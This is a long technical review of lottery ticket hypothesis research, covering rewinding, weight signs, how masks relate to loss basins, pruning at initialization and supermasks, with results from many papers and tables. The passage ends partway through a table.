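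According to the paper's abstract, large networks can also be rewound to initialization, but the experiments support a narrower claim. ResNet-20 is deeper than the digit network but hardly larger, with 274,000 weights against 266,000. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Maene and colleagues estimated that the full experiment would take more than 350 days on their two graphics processors, so they ran a limited version with the learning rate lowered from 0.4 to 0.1. The gap between the sparse and the full network shrank only from 2.4 to 2.0 percentage points, while the full network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.1%. The sparse network was therefore about 3.6 points less accurate at the lower rate than at the higher one.

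Larger batches also lower the accuracy that the ticket has to match. Maene and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed, so training with batches of 2,048 took one sixteenth as many steps as training with batches of 128. The weights stayed closer to their initial values, and the results were not competitive with those from rewinding. Winning tickets therefore exist at initialization for ResNet-20 under large-batch training, which produces a less accurate network. Nobody in this line of work has shown the same for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

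The experiment still helps explain why noise matters. IMP applies the mask from one training run to the next. If noise sends the next run to a different basin, the mask fits a solution that the network is no longer approaching. Maene and colleagues infer that successful tickets return to solutions similar to those that produced their masks.

### Building something or settling a basin

Early training might help by producing useful weight values that the random network lacked, or it might only determine which of several loss basins the network will end in, with most of the useful values forming later.

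The distances that Frankle and colleagues measured suggest that the full ResNet-20 has settled into a basin by step 2,000, but that its individual weights are not yet settled. The network becomes stable at that step, when its weights are still closer to their initial values than to their final ones. Two copies trained from that point end up separated by more than half the distance the network travels during all of training, but the networks on the line between them are all about as accurate.

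By step 500, however, when ResNet-20's sparse subnetwork becomes stable, the full network's error on CIFAR-10 has already fallen from 90%, the rate for random guessing, to about 30%. The fully trained network's error is 8.3%, so nearly three-quarters of the total improvement comes in less than 1% of training. Training can therefore build much of the network's ability while the weights move only a short way.

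*Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* compared the two explanations more directly. Paul and colleagues used different data to produce many rewinding points, then tested which properties of those points predicted the accuracy of the final sparse network. The height of the error barrier between copies trained from a rewinding point was a better predictor than the network's accuracy at that point. This is evidence that the network's position in the loss landscape matters more than how much it has learned, but both properties change during training and the researchers did not vary them independently.

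A matching subnetwork can also exist before the full network's basin is settled. ResNet-50 has one at epoch 5, but the full network is unstable until epoch 18. Paul and colleagues also found good rewinding points before the full network was stable. The mask probably accounts for part of the difference. It removes many of the directions in which two copies could move apart, and it comes from a network that has finished training. Some of what makes the subnetwork's outcome predictable at epoch 5 may therefore come from the end of training rather than the first five epochs.

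Even if the basin that training will reach is already determined at initialization, that does not show that the solution was present then. If the noise is low enough, the initial weights and the data together determine the result. But the starting point fixes the outcome of any deterministic process, including one that constructs the whole solution during training.

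## Which properties of the starting weights matter?

A winning ticket trains better from its original initial weights than from new ones, so the original weights must have some useful property. Their exact values probably don't matter, because Frankle and Carbin's tickets tolerated a good deal of random noise. Noise half as large as the spread of the initial weights barely affected the tickets, and it changes the sign of only about 15% of normally distributed weights. Even noise three times as large as the spread changes about 40% of signs, while drawing new weights changes half. The noisy tickets may therefore have beaten tickets with new weights because they kept more of their original signs. Another possibility is that the weights matter jointly, through the way their sizes and signs fit together.

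### Keeping only the signs

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested the signs separately from the magnitudes. They used the four small networks from Frankle and Carbin's experiments, the digit network and Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, and found masks with IMP. Before retraining a subnetwork, they replaced the original values of its kept weights in one of three ways:

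- They drew new values from the original random distribution.
- They shuffled the kept weights' initial values within each layer.
- They set every kept weight in a layer to the same magnitude, α or −α, where α is the standard deviation of that layer's initial weights.

Zhou and colleagues tried each replacement with and without the signs that the weights had at initialization. All three trained worse than the original tickets without those signs and improved with them, and the shuffled and constant weights then did about as well as the tickets. Statistical tests showed no difference between the tickets and the networks with constant weights, even though a constant weight keeps only its sign from initialization. Zhou and colleagues concluded that training works from almost any starting point with the right signs, but that it is hard for weights to cross the "zero barrier" between positive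 and negative.

The surviving weights could have mostly helpful signs even if the initial signs were random. IMP keeps weights that end far from zero, and a weight that starts with an unhelpful sign has to pass through zero to get far on the other side. If that is hard, unhelpful weights will tend to end near zero, and pruning will remove them. Training would then be selecting a starting point in a fairly literal sense, by filtering the random signs.

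The signs of the starting weights seem to matter most when a network has no spare weights. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) trained a minimal network to predict one step of the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to a fixed rule. When an initialization had trained successfully, flipping one of its signs made training fail about 20% of the time, and flipping four to six lowered the success rate to below 50%.

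### Deeper networks at the rewinding point

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, repeated the sign test on sparse ResNet-20 subnetworks, which match the full network's accuracy only when rewound to about step 500 or later. They gave each kept weight its sign from one step and its magnitude from another, then trained the subnetwork as usual.

Subnetworks with signs from step 500 and magnitudes from initialization did no better than subnetworks with both from initialization. Replacing the magnitudes with new random ones didn't help either. Magnitudes from step 500 with signs from initialization did substantially better, so the change in magnitudes over those 500 steps seems to matter more than the change in signs. The signs mattered more by step 2,000 than at step 500, though only 9% of them had changed in between. Signs from step 2,000 with initial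 magnitudes worked about as well as magnitudes from step 2,000 with initial signs. Neither combination matched subnetworks that kept both the signs and the magnitudes from training.

To test whether the weights' overall distribution was enough, Frankle and colleagues shuffled the values from step 500 or step 2,000. When they shuffled across the whole network or within each layer, accuracy fell to what the initial weights gave. Shuffling within single filters did slightly better, and swapping only weights of the same sign within a filter did better still. But same-sign swaps also moved the weights about half as far, so the signs may not explain the improvement.

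The size of a change to the weights predicted much of its effect on final accuracy. Subnetworks at step 500 kept the benefit of rewinding until the noise reached between half and all of the weights' spread at initialization. Across perturbations, the correlation between the size of the change and final accuracy was −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000. Mixtures of signs and magnitudes fitted this pattern least well, because they changed the weights by similar amounts but gave very different accuracies.

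The weights at the rewinding point thus depend on one another in ways that their signs and distribution don't capture. Initial weights are independent random draws, so this dependence can't come from the initialization alone. Part of it may come from the mask, which keeps weights that worked together in the trained network. But Frankle and colleagues found that they could not get the same benefit without training on something informative.

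"The Early Phase of Neural Network Training" replaced the full network's early training steps with other kinds of training, then ran iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) from the resulting weights. Training on random labels for up to ten epochs gave no benefit, and longer training hurt. Predicting how far an image had been rotated, a task that needs no human labels, worked but took 40 epochs, compared with 1.25 epochs of ordinary training. Blurred images with correct labels also worked after 40 epochs. Combining blurred images with the rotation task failed for ResNet-20 but worked for VGG-13, another image network.

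The network can therefore reach a useful starting point without the labels of its final task, but it seems to need the weights outside the sparse subnetwork to get there. When Frankle and colleagues first trained only a sparse subnetwork on the rotation task, it did no better afterward than a subnetwork rewound to initialization.

### Why a weight gets stuck at zero

According to *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (2025), sign changes are a major obstacle in training sparse networks, and weights can get stuck at zero. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, showed how this happens in a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

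f(x) = a · max{wx, 0}.

The network has to learn max{x, 0}, so any positive a and w whose product is 1 works. The two weights start with equal magnitudes, and the training steps are so small that the weights change continuously.

Suppose that w is positive and a is negative. For positive x the network's output is negative when it should be positive. The weights change at the rates

da/dt = c · w(1 − aw) and dw/dt = c · a(1 − aw),

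where c is a positive number that depends on the inputs. If w = 0.5 and a = −0.5, a rises and w falls, both at a rate of 0.625c. But each rate is proportional to the other weight, so the closer the two get to zero, the more slowly they move, and neither ever crosses. If w is negative instead, the neuron responds only to negative inputs, for which the right output is zero. Training then shrinks both weights toward zero, and the neuron never learns to respond to positive inputs. It succeeds only if both weights start positive, so with random signs it fails three times out of four.

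Extra inputs help one of the two weights change sign. Suppose the neuron has ten inputs and only the first matters. Even if the first weight is negative, the other nine inputs can make the neuron respond to some examples in which the first input is positive. Raising the first weight lowers the error on those examples. When that weight reaches zero, the neuron still responds because of the other inputs, so the slope doesn't vanish and the weight becomes positive. The output weight a still can't cross zero, because its square always equals the sum of the squares of the ten input weights, so all ten would have to be zero at the same time.

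Pruning can then remove the nine useless inputs, but IMP returns the remaining weight to its negative initial value, and without the other inputs it gets stuck there. A variant called learning-rate rewinding avoids this by keeping the trained weights after each round and restarting only the learning-rate schedule. The weight keeps its new sign, so the chance of failure falls from three quarters to one half. In simulations with ten inputs, learning-rate rewinding succeeded whenever the parameter a started positive, while IMP also needed the first input weight to start positive.

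*Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) examined whether rewriting the weights in a different form could replace the extra inputs. Its method, Sign-In, trains each weight as the product of two numbers, which lets the weight a change sign when w starts positive. But Gadhikar and colleagues proved that no continuous rewriting of this kind can solve the problem for the single-input neuron when w starts negative, because w would have to pass through zero, where the neuron outputs zero for every input and neither weight receives a gradient. On ImageNet, Sign-In raised the accuracy of a randomly chosen subnetwork with 10% of ResNet-50's weights from 71.6% to 72.2%, still below the accuracy of methods that train the full network first.

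Training in ordinary networks takes discrete, noisy steps, so a weight can jump over zero, but it has to come close first. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) showed in *Sign Lock-In* that repeated sign changes should therefore be rare. If h is the chance that a weight ever comes close to zero, and g is an upper limit on its chance of coming back after it has moved away, then the chance of at least k sign changes is at most h · gᵏ⁻¹, apart from a small correction for unusually large steps. For example, if h were 10% and g were 20%, at most 2% of weights would change sign at least twice.

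Experiments on larger networks fit the single-neuron account. Gadhikar and Burkholz trained ResNets on three small-image datasets and found that learning-rate rewinding changed weight signs mainly in the early pruning rounds, when many weights remained. IMP, which they rewound to an early training step, flipped signs back and forth from round to round. When they ran IMP with the mask and signs found by learning-rate rewinding, it matched that method's accuracy, even though they reset the magnitudes every round.

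The extra weights also help later in training. The pruning method AC/DC alternates between dense phases, which train all the weights, and sparse phases, which train only the largest. In *AC/DC on a Budget*, Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026) found that when a dense phase brings back the missing weights, many are near zero but have large gradients, so they can grow quickly in either direction. After an initial dense period, the weights in the final mask made most of their last sign changes in dense phases.

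### Where the useful signs come from

If a subnetwork's useful signs were present at initialization, training has selected a good starting point, but if the weights acquire those signs during training, it has built part of the solution. Zhou and colleagues' experiments on small networks support selection, while experiments on larger networks mostly suggest that training builds part of the solution.

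Gadhikar and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks that had 90% of their weights removed during training on ImageNet, and retrained the resulting subnetworks from several starting points. Besides AC/DC, they used RiGL, which periodically removes connections with small weights and adds missing ones with large gradients, and STR, which learns a threshold below which weights become zero. The table shows each subnetwork's accuracy when it kept only its mask and some of what its weights had learned, with the rest random.

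| What the subnetwork keeps | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pruning method, for comparison | 74.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Mask and final signs | 74.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Mask and signs from epoch 10 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Mask and final magnitudes | 70.9% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Mask only | 70.6% | 71.9% | 68.4% |

Combining the mask with the final signs recovered the full accuracy, while combining it with the final magnitudes improved accuracy little or not at all. About half of the final signs differed from those at initialization, as many as chance would produce, so a weight's initial sign did not predict the sign it needed. Most sign changes happened in the first ten epochs. Nittala and colleagues likewise found that most weights in the final mask of a smaller ResNet had their final signs by the end of the initial period of dense training. However, they counted weights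 that never changed sign together with those that changed early, so their result shows when the signs settled but not how many were right at initialization.

These results seem to contradict the perturbation experiments on ResNet-20, in which signs were not enough. In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) attributed the difference to the normalization layers, which rescale and shift the signals between other layers. The scales start at 1 and almost always stay positive, and the shifts start at 0, so copying only the signs of these values preserves almost no information. When they randomized the magnitudes of subnetworks found by learning-rate rewinding but kept the signs, the subnetworks did well only if their normalization layers kept their trained values.

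To remove this dependence, Oh and colleagues ran the network at each step of the mask search with a random mixture of the current and initial normalization values, so that the solution would still work after a reset. They then transferred the mask and signs to a new random network and trained it normally. With 27% of its weights, ResNet-50 reached 74.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% for the full network and 73.2% when the signs came from ordinary learning-rate rewinding. With 14% of its weights, it reached 73.7%.

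Timing may also explain part of the disagreement, because signs taken early in training may not yet be the right ones. Step 500 in the ResNet-20 experiments is little more than one epoch into training, and in the ImageNet experiments even using the signs from epoch 10 lowered accuracy by up to two percentage points.

The method of Oh and colleagues works from any random initialization, so the original starting values can't have been special. The subnetwork needs a mask and one sign per kept weight, both of which come from training. This favors the view that training constructs the subnetwork rather than selecting one already present, although training has to supply much less than a full set of weight values.

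The strongest evidence on the other side comes from ordinary training without pruning. Sakai and Ichikawa trained a Transformer language model and counted the weights whose sign differed from initialization. The share rose early in training but typically stayed well below half. Signs were also more stable in larger models, across sizes from about 30 million to more than 10 billion weights. The ImageNet figure of about half comes from networks that kept only a tenth of their weights, so the two measurements don't directly conflict.

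The persistence of a network's initial signs is only weak evidence that training selected them for being useful, because a dense network can apparently adjust its magnitudes to suit many different sign patterns. The signs in trained networks were statistically almost indistinguishable from coin flips. Sakai and Ichikawa started a Transformer from a sign pattern chosen in advance because it was easy to compress, and penalized weights for coming close to zero. Sign changes became rare, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by about one point, which they considered a small loss.

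## Does a winning ticket depend on the training run that found it?

A winning ticket combines a network's weights from before training with a mask chosen after training. The mask keeps the connections that one good solution uses, so the ticket may succeed because retraining finds that solution again.

### Relearning the pruning solution

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) argued in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* that tickets succeed in this way. They first checked whether tickets are simply easier to train. Sparse networks with random weights tend to have very small gradients, so they learn slowly at first. Tickets also had small gradients at initialization and early in training, yet they learned quickly. They therefore compared tickets with the pruning solution, the trained and pruned network that supplied the mask.

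They removed 95% of the weights in LeNet5, a small network for handwritten digits, and reset the rest to their initial values. In ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, they removed 80% and rewound the rest to their values from about the sixth epoch. Each mask came from gradual pruning during a single training run, not from rounds of IMP. With each mask, they trained five networks from the ticket's weights and five from new random weights.

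Before training, the LeNet5 ticket was 13.61 from the pruning solution, measured by the Euclidean distance between their weights, and the random starts were 17.46 away. After training, the tickets were less than a third as far from the pruning solution as the networks with random starts. For ResNet-50, the trained tickets were 39.35 away and the networks with random starts were 215.98 away.

The head start is expected, because the pruning solution consists of the ticket's own initial weights plus the changes that training made to them, so it will usually resemble those weights more than an unrelated random draw. The distances after training are more informative, but two nearby networks can still lie in different basins. Evci and colleagues therefore measured the loss along the straight line from each trained network to the pruning solution. They found no barrier for the tickets and a clear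 barrier for the networks with random starts.

They also compared the networks' predictions. Disagreement is the share of test images that two networks classify differently. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which helps most when the networks make different mistakes.

| Group of five networks | LeNet5: disagreement | LeNet5: ensemble gain | ResNet-50: disagreement | ResNet-50: ensemble gain |
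|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 0.0043 | 0.06 points | 0.0894 | 0.54 points |
| Same mask, random start | 0.0316 | 0.96 points | 0.2039 | 2.89 points |
| Separately pruned networks | 0.0214 | 0.77 points | 0.1620 | 2.15 points |

The five LeNet5 networks in the second row all started from the same random weights, so a shared start does not explain why the tickets agreed so closely. High accuracy also does not explain why the tickets' ensembles gained so little. On ImageNet, the separately pruned networks were as accurate as the tickets, at about 75.7%, but their ensemble gained four times as much. The LeNet5 tickets disagreed with the pruning solution on 0.89% of test images, only slightly more than the 0.77% for networks that resumed training from the pruning solution itself.

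Evci and colleagues concluded that winning tickets may succeed because of the pruning algorithm rather than their initial weights. Their account would also explain why tickets tolerate noise in those weights, since a perturbed initialization works as long as it stays in the same basin.

### Is a start in the right basin lucky?

All of this evidence is consistent with the view that winning tickets have lucky initializations. If a ticket finds the pruning solution again because its weights start in the right basin, that is still a property of the initialization that the new random weights lacked.

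But almost any start could have this property, because a mask is matched to the weights that produced it. The start is lucky only if most other starts would have led to worse solutions. Evci and colleagues' separately pruned networks came from five different initializations, and their ImageNet accuracies varied by only about 0.13 percentage points, so each start led to a solution about as good as the one the ticket relearned. The ticket's weights were specially suited to its mask, but there is no sign that they were better than other random weights.

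In large networks, the basin depends on SGD noise as well as the initialization, so the same initial weights of ResNet-50 can end up in different basins. In ResNet-50, the weights that relearned the pruning solution had already trained for about six epochs.

### Moving a mask to another network

If the initialization matters only in relation to the mask, a different initialization should also work once the mask is adjusted to fit it. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested this prediction using a symmetry of neural networks. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A layer of d neurons has d! possible orders, so every solution has many equivalent copies elsewhere in weight space.

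A mask identifies neurons by their position. Suppose that it keeps the connections from the center of the image to neuron 3 because neuron 3 learned to detect vertical strokes. In a network with different initial weights, neuron 8 might learn that job instead, and the mask would then keep the wrong connections. Adnan and colleagues corrected for this as follows:

1. Train two full networks, A and B, from different random weights.
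2. Use IMP to find a mask for A.
3. Give both networks the same images and reorder A's neurons, layer by layer, so that the responses of matching neurons correlate as strongly as possible.
4. Reorder the mask in the same way, apply it to B's weights at epoch k, and train the subnetwork.

The table shows test accuracy after removing 95% of the weights. "Original start" means A's weights with A's mask.

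| Network (images) | k | Original start | New start, same mask | New start, reordered mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 0 | 87.8% | 86.9% | 87.2% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 25 | 90.4% | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider (CIFAR-10) | 25 | 96.1% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider (CIFAR-100) | 25 | 81.6% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 25 | 68.1% | 60.8% | 62.8% |

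At k = 0, reordering the mask made little difference, but the original start had little advantage to transfer. After rewinding, the reordered mask consistently beat the unchanged one. In the widest network, reordering removed the whole gap on CIFAR-10 and about two-thirds of it on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, the alignment removed only about a quarter of the gap. Finding the best order is computationally hard, so Adnan and colleagues used an approximate method with a small part of the ImageNet training data. They suspect that better matching would close more of the gap. The results for wider networks support this, since the method aligns those networks more accurately. But some of the remaining gap could also come from something particular to A's weights, and this experiment can't separate the two causes.

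These results weaken the claim that one particular initialization was lucky. Other initializations can use essentially the same mask, so the luck lies in the match between mask and weights. Bebchuk and Shavit reached a similar view from their small logic networks, describing a ticket as "a mask and its initial values, not just a mask". However, Adnan and colleagues did not test the fully connected digit network in which Frankle and Carbin first found tickets. A lucky start might matter more in small networks, which have fewer neurons that could perform each function.

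The experiment also relies on hindsight. To reorder the mask, Adnan and colleagues had to train B to learn which role each of its neurons would end up with. They report that the matching also works with weights from earlier in B's training, but that still requires some training.

The reordered masks also support the relearning account, in which tickets keep returning to one solution. In ResNet-20 with 90% of its weights removed, five networks trained from different starts, each with its own reordered mask, disagreed on 10.7% of test images, compared with 3.5% for five tickets. The networks with reordered masks were individually less accurate than the tickets (89.4% against 91.2%), but their ensemble was slightly more accurate (91.8% against 91.4%).

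### What a mask contains in a linear model

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. Elesedy, Kanade and Teh (2020), in *Lottery Tickets in Linear Models*, analyzed a version of IMP that trains such a model to the lowest possible loss and removes one weight in each round.

Suppose a model has three features, whose values on four training examples are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the correct outputs are 6, 4, 2 and 0. These features are uncorrelated, so training brings each weight to the average product of its feature with the correct outputs. The weights become 3, 2 and 1. IMP removes the third weight, the smallest, whatever the initial weights were.

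In general, with n examples and uncorrelated features scaled to the same size, the trained weight of feature i is

wᵢ = (φᵢ · y) / n,

where φᵢ lists the feature's values on the examples and y lists the correct outputs. The smallest weight belongs to the feature that is least aligned with the outputs. Elesedy and colleagues showed that IMP follows the same rule when the features are only weakly correlated. If the features are nearly identical, it hardly matters which one IMP removes.

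They also proved that IMP can recover a sparse rule from noisy data. Suppose that only a few features truly affect the output. Given enough examples, and a condition that rules out confusing the true rule with other combinations of features, IMP will very probably keep every feature whose true weight is at least γ. The number of examples needed is

n ≥ (8σ² / (γ²λ)) · log(2p/δ),

where σ measures the noise, p is the number of features, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which equals 1 for uncorrelated features of standard size. With 100 such features, noise of σ = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, 266 examples are enough to keep every feature whose true weight is at least 0.5.

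In the three-feature model, the mask depends on the data but not on the initialization, because training reaches the same lowest point from anywhere. When a model has more features than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and the initial weights influence which one training reaches. The theorem assumes that all the weights start at zero, which avoids this problem. Neural networks have many separate good solutions, so a mask from one of them reflects both the data and the particular solution that the run reached.

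### What a mask contains in a neural network

*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the information in a network's mask geometrically. In a network with three weights, the mask (1, 0, 1) fixes the second weight at zero, which confines training to a plane in the three-dimensional weight space. Each further round of IMP confines training to a smaller subspace inside the last one.

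Each solution that IMP finds lies in a region of weight settings that are about as accurate and can be reached from it in a straight line without crossing an error barrier. Paul and colleagues asked whether the smaller subspace left by the next round of pruning still passes through this region. They tested ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by measuring the error along the line between the solutions of successive rounds.

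At higher sparsities, successive solutions lay in the same region when both matched the full network's accuracy, but not when IMP failed. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, rewinding to step 5,000 produced solutions that matched the full network and were connected to each other. Solutions from rewinding to initialization or step 1,250 were not connected and did not match it. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, rewinding to step 2,000 worked, but rewinding to initialization or step 250 did not. The first round is an exception because the full network may not yet be stable at the rewinding point. But with 80% of the weights left, the pruned network has so many good solutions that it can reach a different one without losing accuracy.

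Paul and colleagues concluded that a mask identifies a subspace containing good solutions close to the previous solution. The mask doesn't specify the weights of those solutions, so training still has to find them. But a random mask, or one that removes the smallest weights at the rewinding point, leads to higher error, so the choice of subspace must depend on information from later in training.

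Removing weights also changes the starting point, so training might not return to the same region. Paul and colleagues added random noise to the starting weights, as large as the change the next pruning round would make. Whenever IMP could find a matching subnetwork, the noisy network also trained to a solution in the same region. The starting weights therefore don't need any special property beyond leading to that region.

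On ImageNet, the solutions of successive rounds were connected, but a barrier separated the earliest matching solution from the last. Adnan and colleagues suspect that such barriers are partly an artifact of averaging two solutions, which makes the neurons' responses vary too little. After correcting for this, they found only a small barrier between the full network's solution and the ticket's. If they are right, the ticket relearns something very close to the full network's solution.

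### Why IMP needs several rounds

Paul and colleagues' geometry also explains why removing most of the weights at once works badly. Pruning moves the solution a distance R, and from there the smaller subspace has to intersect the region of good solutions. This is easier if the region is wide, meaning the loss is flat around the solution.

Let rᵢ be the distance that the network can move in direction i before its error rises by a small amount ε. If λᵢ is the curvature of the error in that direction, rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ), so flatter directions have a larger rᵢ. For a network with D remaining weights, the theory allows pruning to remove at most about

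(1/D) · Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

of them in one round. Suppose that half the directions are flat, with rᵢ = 2R, and the other half are steep, with rᵢ = R/3. The fractions are 0.8 and 0.1, so the limit is 45% of the weights. If pruning moved the solution twice as far, the limit would fall to about 26%. Removing more weights moves the solution further, so a large cut lowers the very limit that it has to stay under.

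The formula treats the new subspace as randomly oriented. It accurately predicted when removing random weights would succeed. Removing the smallest weights sometimes worked slightly beyond the predicted limit, because small weights tend to lie in flat directions. The limit fell as the networks became sparser, because their error landscapes became steeper.

Each round of pruning leaves few small weights, so retraining must produce new ones before the next round. Retraining does this after rewinding either the weights or the learning rate. Continuing to train at a low learning rate does not, so the next cut moves the solution out of the low-error region. When Paul and colleagues adjusted the size of each cut to stay inside that region, they reached the same sparsity on CIFAR-100 in 7 rounds instead of 11. The faster method still needs a completed training run for each round.

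### Choosing a mask before training

If the initial weights determined which subnetwork would succeed, an experimenter might be able to pick it out without training. Three well-known methods try to do this by scoring every weight in the untrained network and removing those with the worst scores:

- SNIP multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss for that weight, using a sample of the training data. It keeps the weights whose products are furthest from zero, because removing them should change the loss most.
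- GraSP also uses a sample of data and keeps the weights whose removal would most reduce the network's gradients.
- SynFlow uses no data. It makes every weight positive, feeds in an input of ones, and keeps the weights that contribute most to the total output. It prunes in 100 small steps to avoid emptying a whole layer.

The neuron has weights 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, inputs of 1 and a correct output of 0.8. The slope of the loss is −2.4 for every weight, so the SNIP scores are 1.2, 2.88 and 0.72. If one weight had to be removed, SNIP and SynFlow would remove 0.3, and GraSP would remove 0.5 because that leaves the largest gradients. All three methods are designed to find a network that will train well, so none of them would remove −1.2, even though doing so gives the correct output without any training.

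*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods with random pruning and with magnitude pruning, before and after training. On VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow could remove up to 59% of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with 20% for random pruning and 93.1% for magnitude pruning after training. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, no method that pruned before training matched the full network's accuracy at sparsities where random pruning failed to.

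Frankle and colleagues then tested whether the early methods had identified which individual weights to keep. They randomly shuffled the mask within each layer, keeping the same number of weights, and also repeated the earlier control with new initial weights. Neither change reduced accuracy for SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow or magnitude pruning at initialization, and shuffling sometimes improved it. Both changes reduced accuracy for magnitude pruning after training. The early methods had therefore found useful proportions of weights to keep in each layer, but not particular connections that mattered.

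They also reversed the scores, removing the weights each method ranked most important. This lowered accuracy for every early method except GraSP, whose results didn't change.

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave CIFAR-10 images random labels and shuffled their pixels, then used this corrupted data to choose a mask with SNIP, GraSP or the original lottery ticket method. They trained the resulting subnetworks on the real images, and these did as well as subnetworks whose masks came from real data. Shuffling the masks within each layer made no difference either.

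If only the proportion of weights kept in each layer matters, no pruning method is necessary. Su and colleagues chose simple proportions in advance and randomly picked which weights to keep. With 90% of the weights removed, VGG-19 reached 93.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one of these "random tickets", compared with 93.66% for a lottery ticket and 93.70% for the full network.

This does not show that winning tickets are random subnetworks. Su and colleagues reset the weights to initialization in deep networks with standard training settings, where others had already found that the original initial weights give no advantage. They also pruned in one round, though they report that several rounds hardly helped. Tickets with weights from partway through training did pass their checks, so the choice of connections mattered once the network was partly trained.

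Frankle and colleagues found the same change when they applied the early pruning methods later in training. Accuracy improved for SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning, and it began to matter which connections were kept. On ResNet-20, magnitude pruning did not match a ticket rewound to step 1,000 until it was applied at step 25,000. On VGG-16, it did not match a ticket rewound to step 2,000 until step 26,000. Both methods could use the weights at the rewinding point, but only the ticket's mask used information from the end of training, so the comparison gives a sense of how much that information helps.

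*No Free Prune* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation. Choosing a mask to suit the data is itself a way of fitting the data, so it can raise a sparse network's effective number of parameters above the number of weights that remain. The theory predicts a larger effect for masks from trained networks than for masks from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow. The effect is practical to measure directly only in very small networks, so the experiments rely on indirect measures, such as how much random data a sparse network can memorize.

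The initial weights may still contain usable clues even though four methods failed, and a more recent method did better. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* describes a search that gives each weight a probability of being kept and then keeps the most probable ones. On ResNet-20, its tickets consistently beat versions with shuffled masks, new weights or reversed choices, especially when few weights remained. It kept similar proportions of weights in each layer to other methods, so its advantage probably came from the individual weights it chose. Zhou and colleagues had also found masks that make an untrained network perform far above chance, so some subsets of random weights are more useful than others.

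## How can masking alone make an untrained network work?

Some masks turn a random network into a working classifier without changing any of the weights they keep. Zhou and colleagues found a reason while studying why pruning sets weights to zero and not to some other value. They found that most of the removed weights had been moving toward zero during training, so setting them to zero does part of what training would have done.

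### Masking as a form of training

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the zero itself matters by holding the pruned weights at their random initial values instead of at zero, in the digit network and in Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6. These networks did clearly worse than the ones with zeros, except at high sparsities, where so many zeros leave many dead connections.

If a weight starts at 0.4 and training shrinks it to 0.05, magnitude pruning sets it to 0, close to its trained value. If training instead grows the weight to 0.9, pruning keeps it, and IMP resets it to 0.4. The mask therefore reproduces many of the movements toward zero but none of those away from it.

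If this explains the benefit of zeros, a network should do better when pruned weights that moved away from zero during training are held at their initial values. Zhou and colleagues set a pruned weight to zero only if training had shrunk it, and otherwise held it at its initial value. The resulting networks matched ordinary tickets at low sparsities and beat them at high ones. The networks did even better when kept weights that had shrunk also started from zero. As a control, Zhou and colleagues reversed the rule for pruned weights, zeroing only those that had moved away from zero. This did worse than leaving every pruned weight at its initial value.

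### Masks taken from a trained network

If removing weights is a form of training, a mask should improve a network whose remaining weights are untrained. An untrained network choosing among ten classes is right about 10% of the time, with or without a random mask. A mask from magnitude pruning raised the digit network's accuracy to nearly 40% with the remaining weights still at their initial values. Zhou and colleagues named such masks supermasks.

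They then tried a rule that kept only weights that ended training far from zero and with the same sign they started with. Ordinary magnitude pruning would keep a weight that went from −0.3 to 0.8, but the new rule removes it because its initial value has the wrong sign. The masked initial weights reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. Replacing each kept weight with a constant of the same sign raised accuracy to as much as 86% and 41%. The random magnitudes therefore hurt accuracy more than they helped, which fits the sign experiments on the same four networks.

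These masks came from a network that had already learned the task, so they brought information from training into the random network. Zhou and colleagues next looked for a mask without training any weights.

### Learning the mask directly

"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" describes a method that gives each weight a number m and uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), to convert it into the probability of keeping that weight. The probability is 50% at m = 0 and 88% at m = 2. At each training step, a mask was drawn from these probabilities, with one weighted coin flip (a Bernoulli draw) per weight, and SGD adjusted the values of m while the weights stayed at initialization. The final accuracy was the average over ten masks drawn from the trained probabilities.

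In some runs they also rescaled the weights during the search. If a mask kept a quarter of a layer's weights, they multiplied the remaining weights by four. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying a whole layer by a positive number can't change which class scores highest, so the rescaling probably helped by making the masks easier to train.

The table shows test accuracy for the best sparsity in each case.

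| Network (images) | Mask from trained network, initial weights | Learned mask, initial weights | Learned mask, signed constants, rescaled | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network (MNIST) | 79.3% | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
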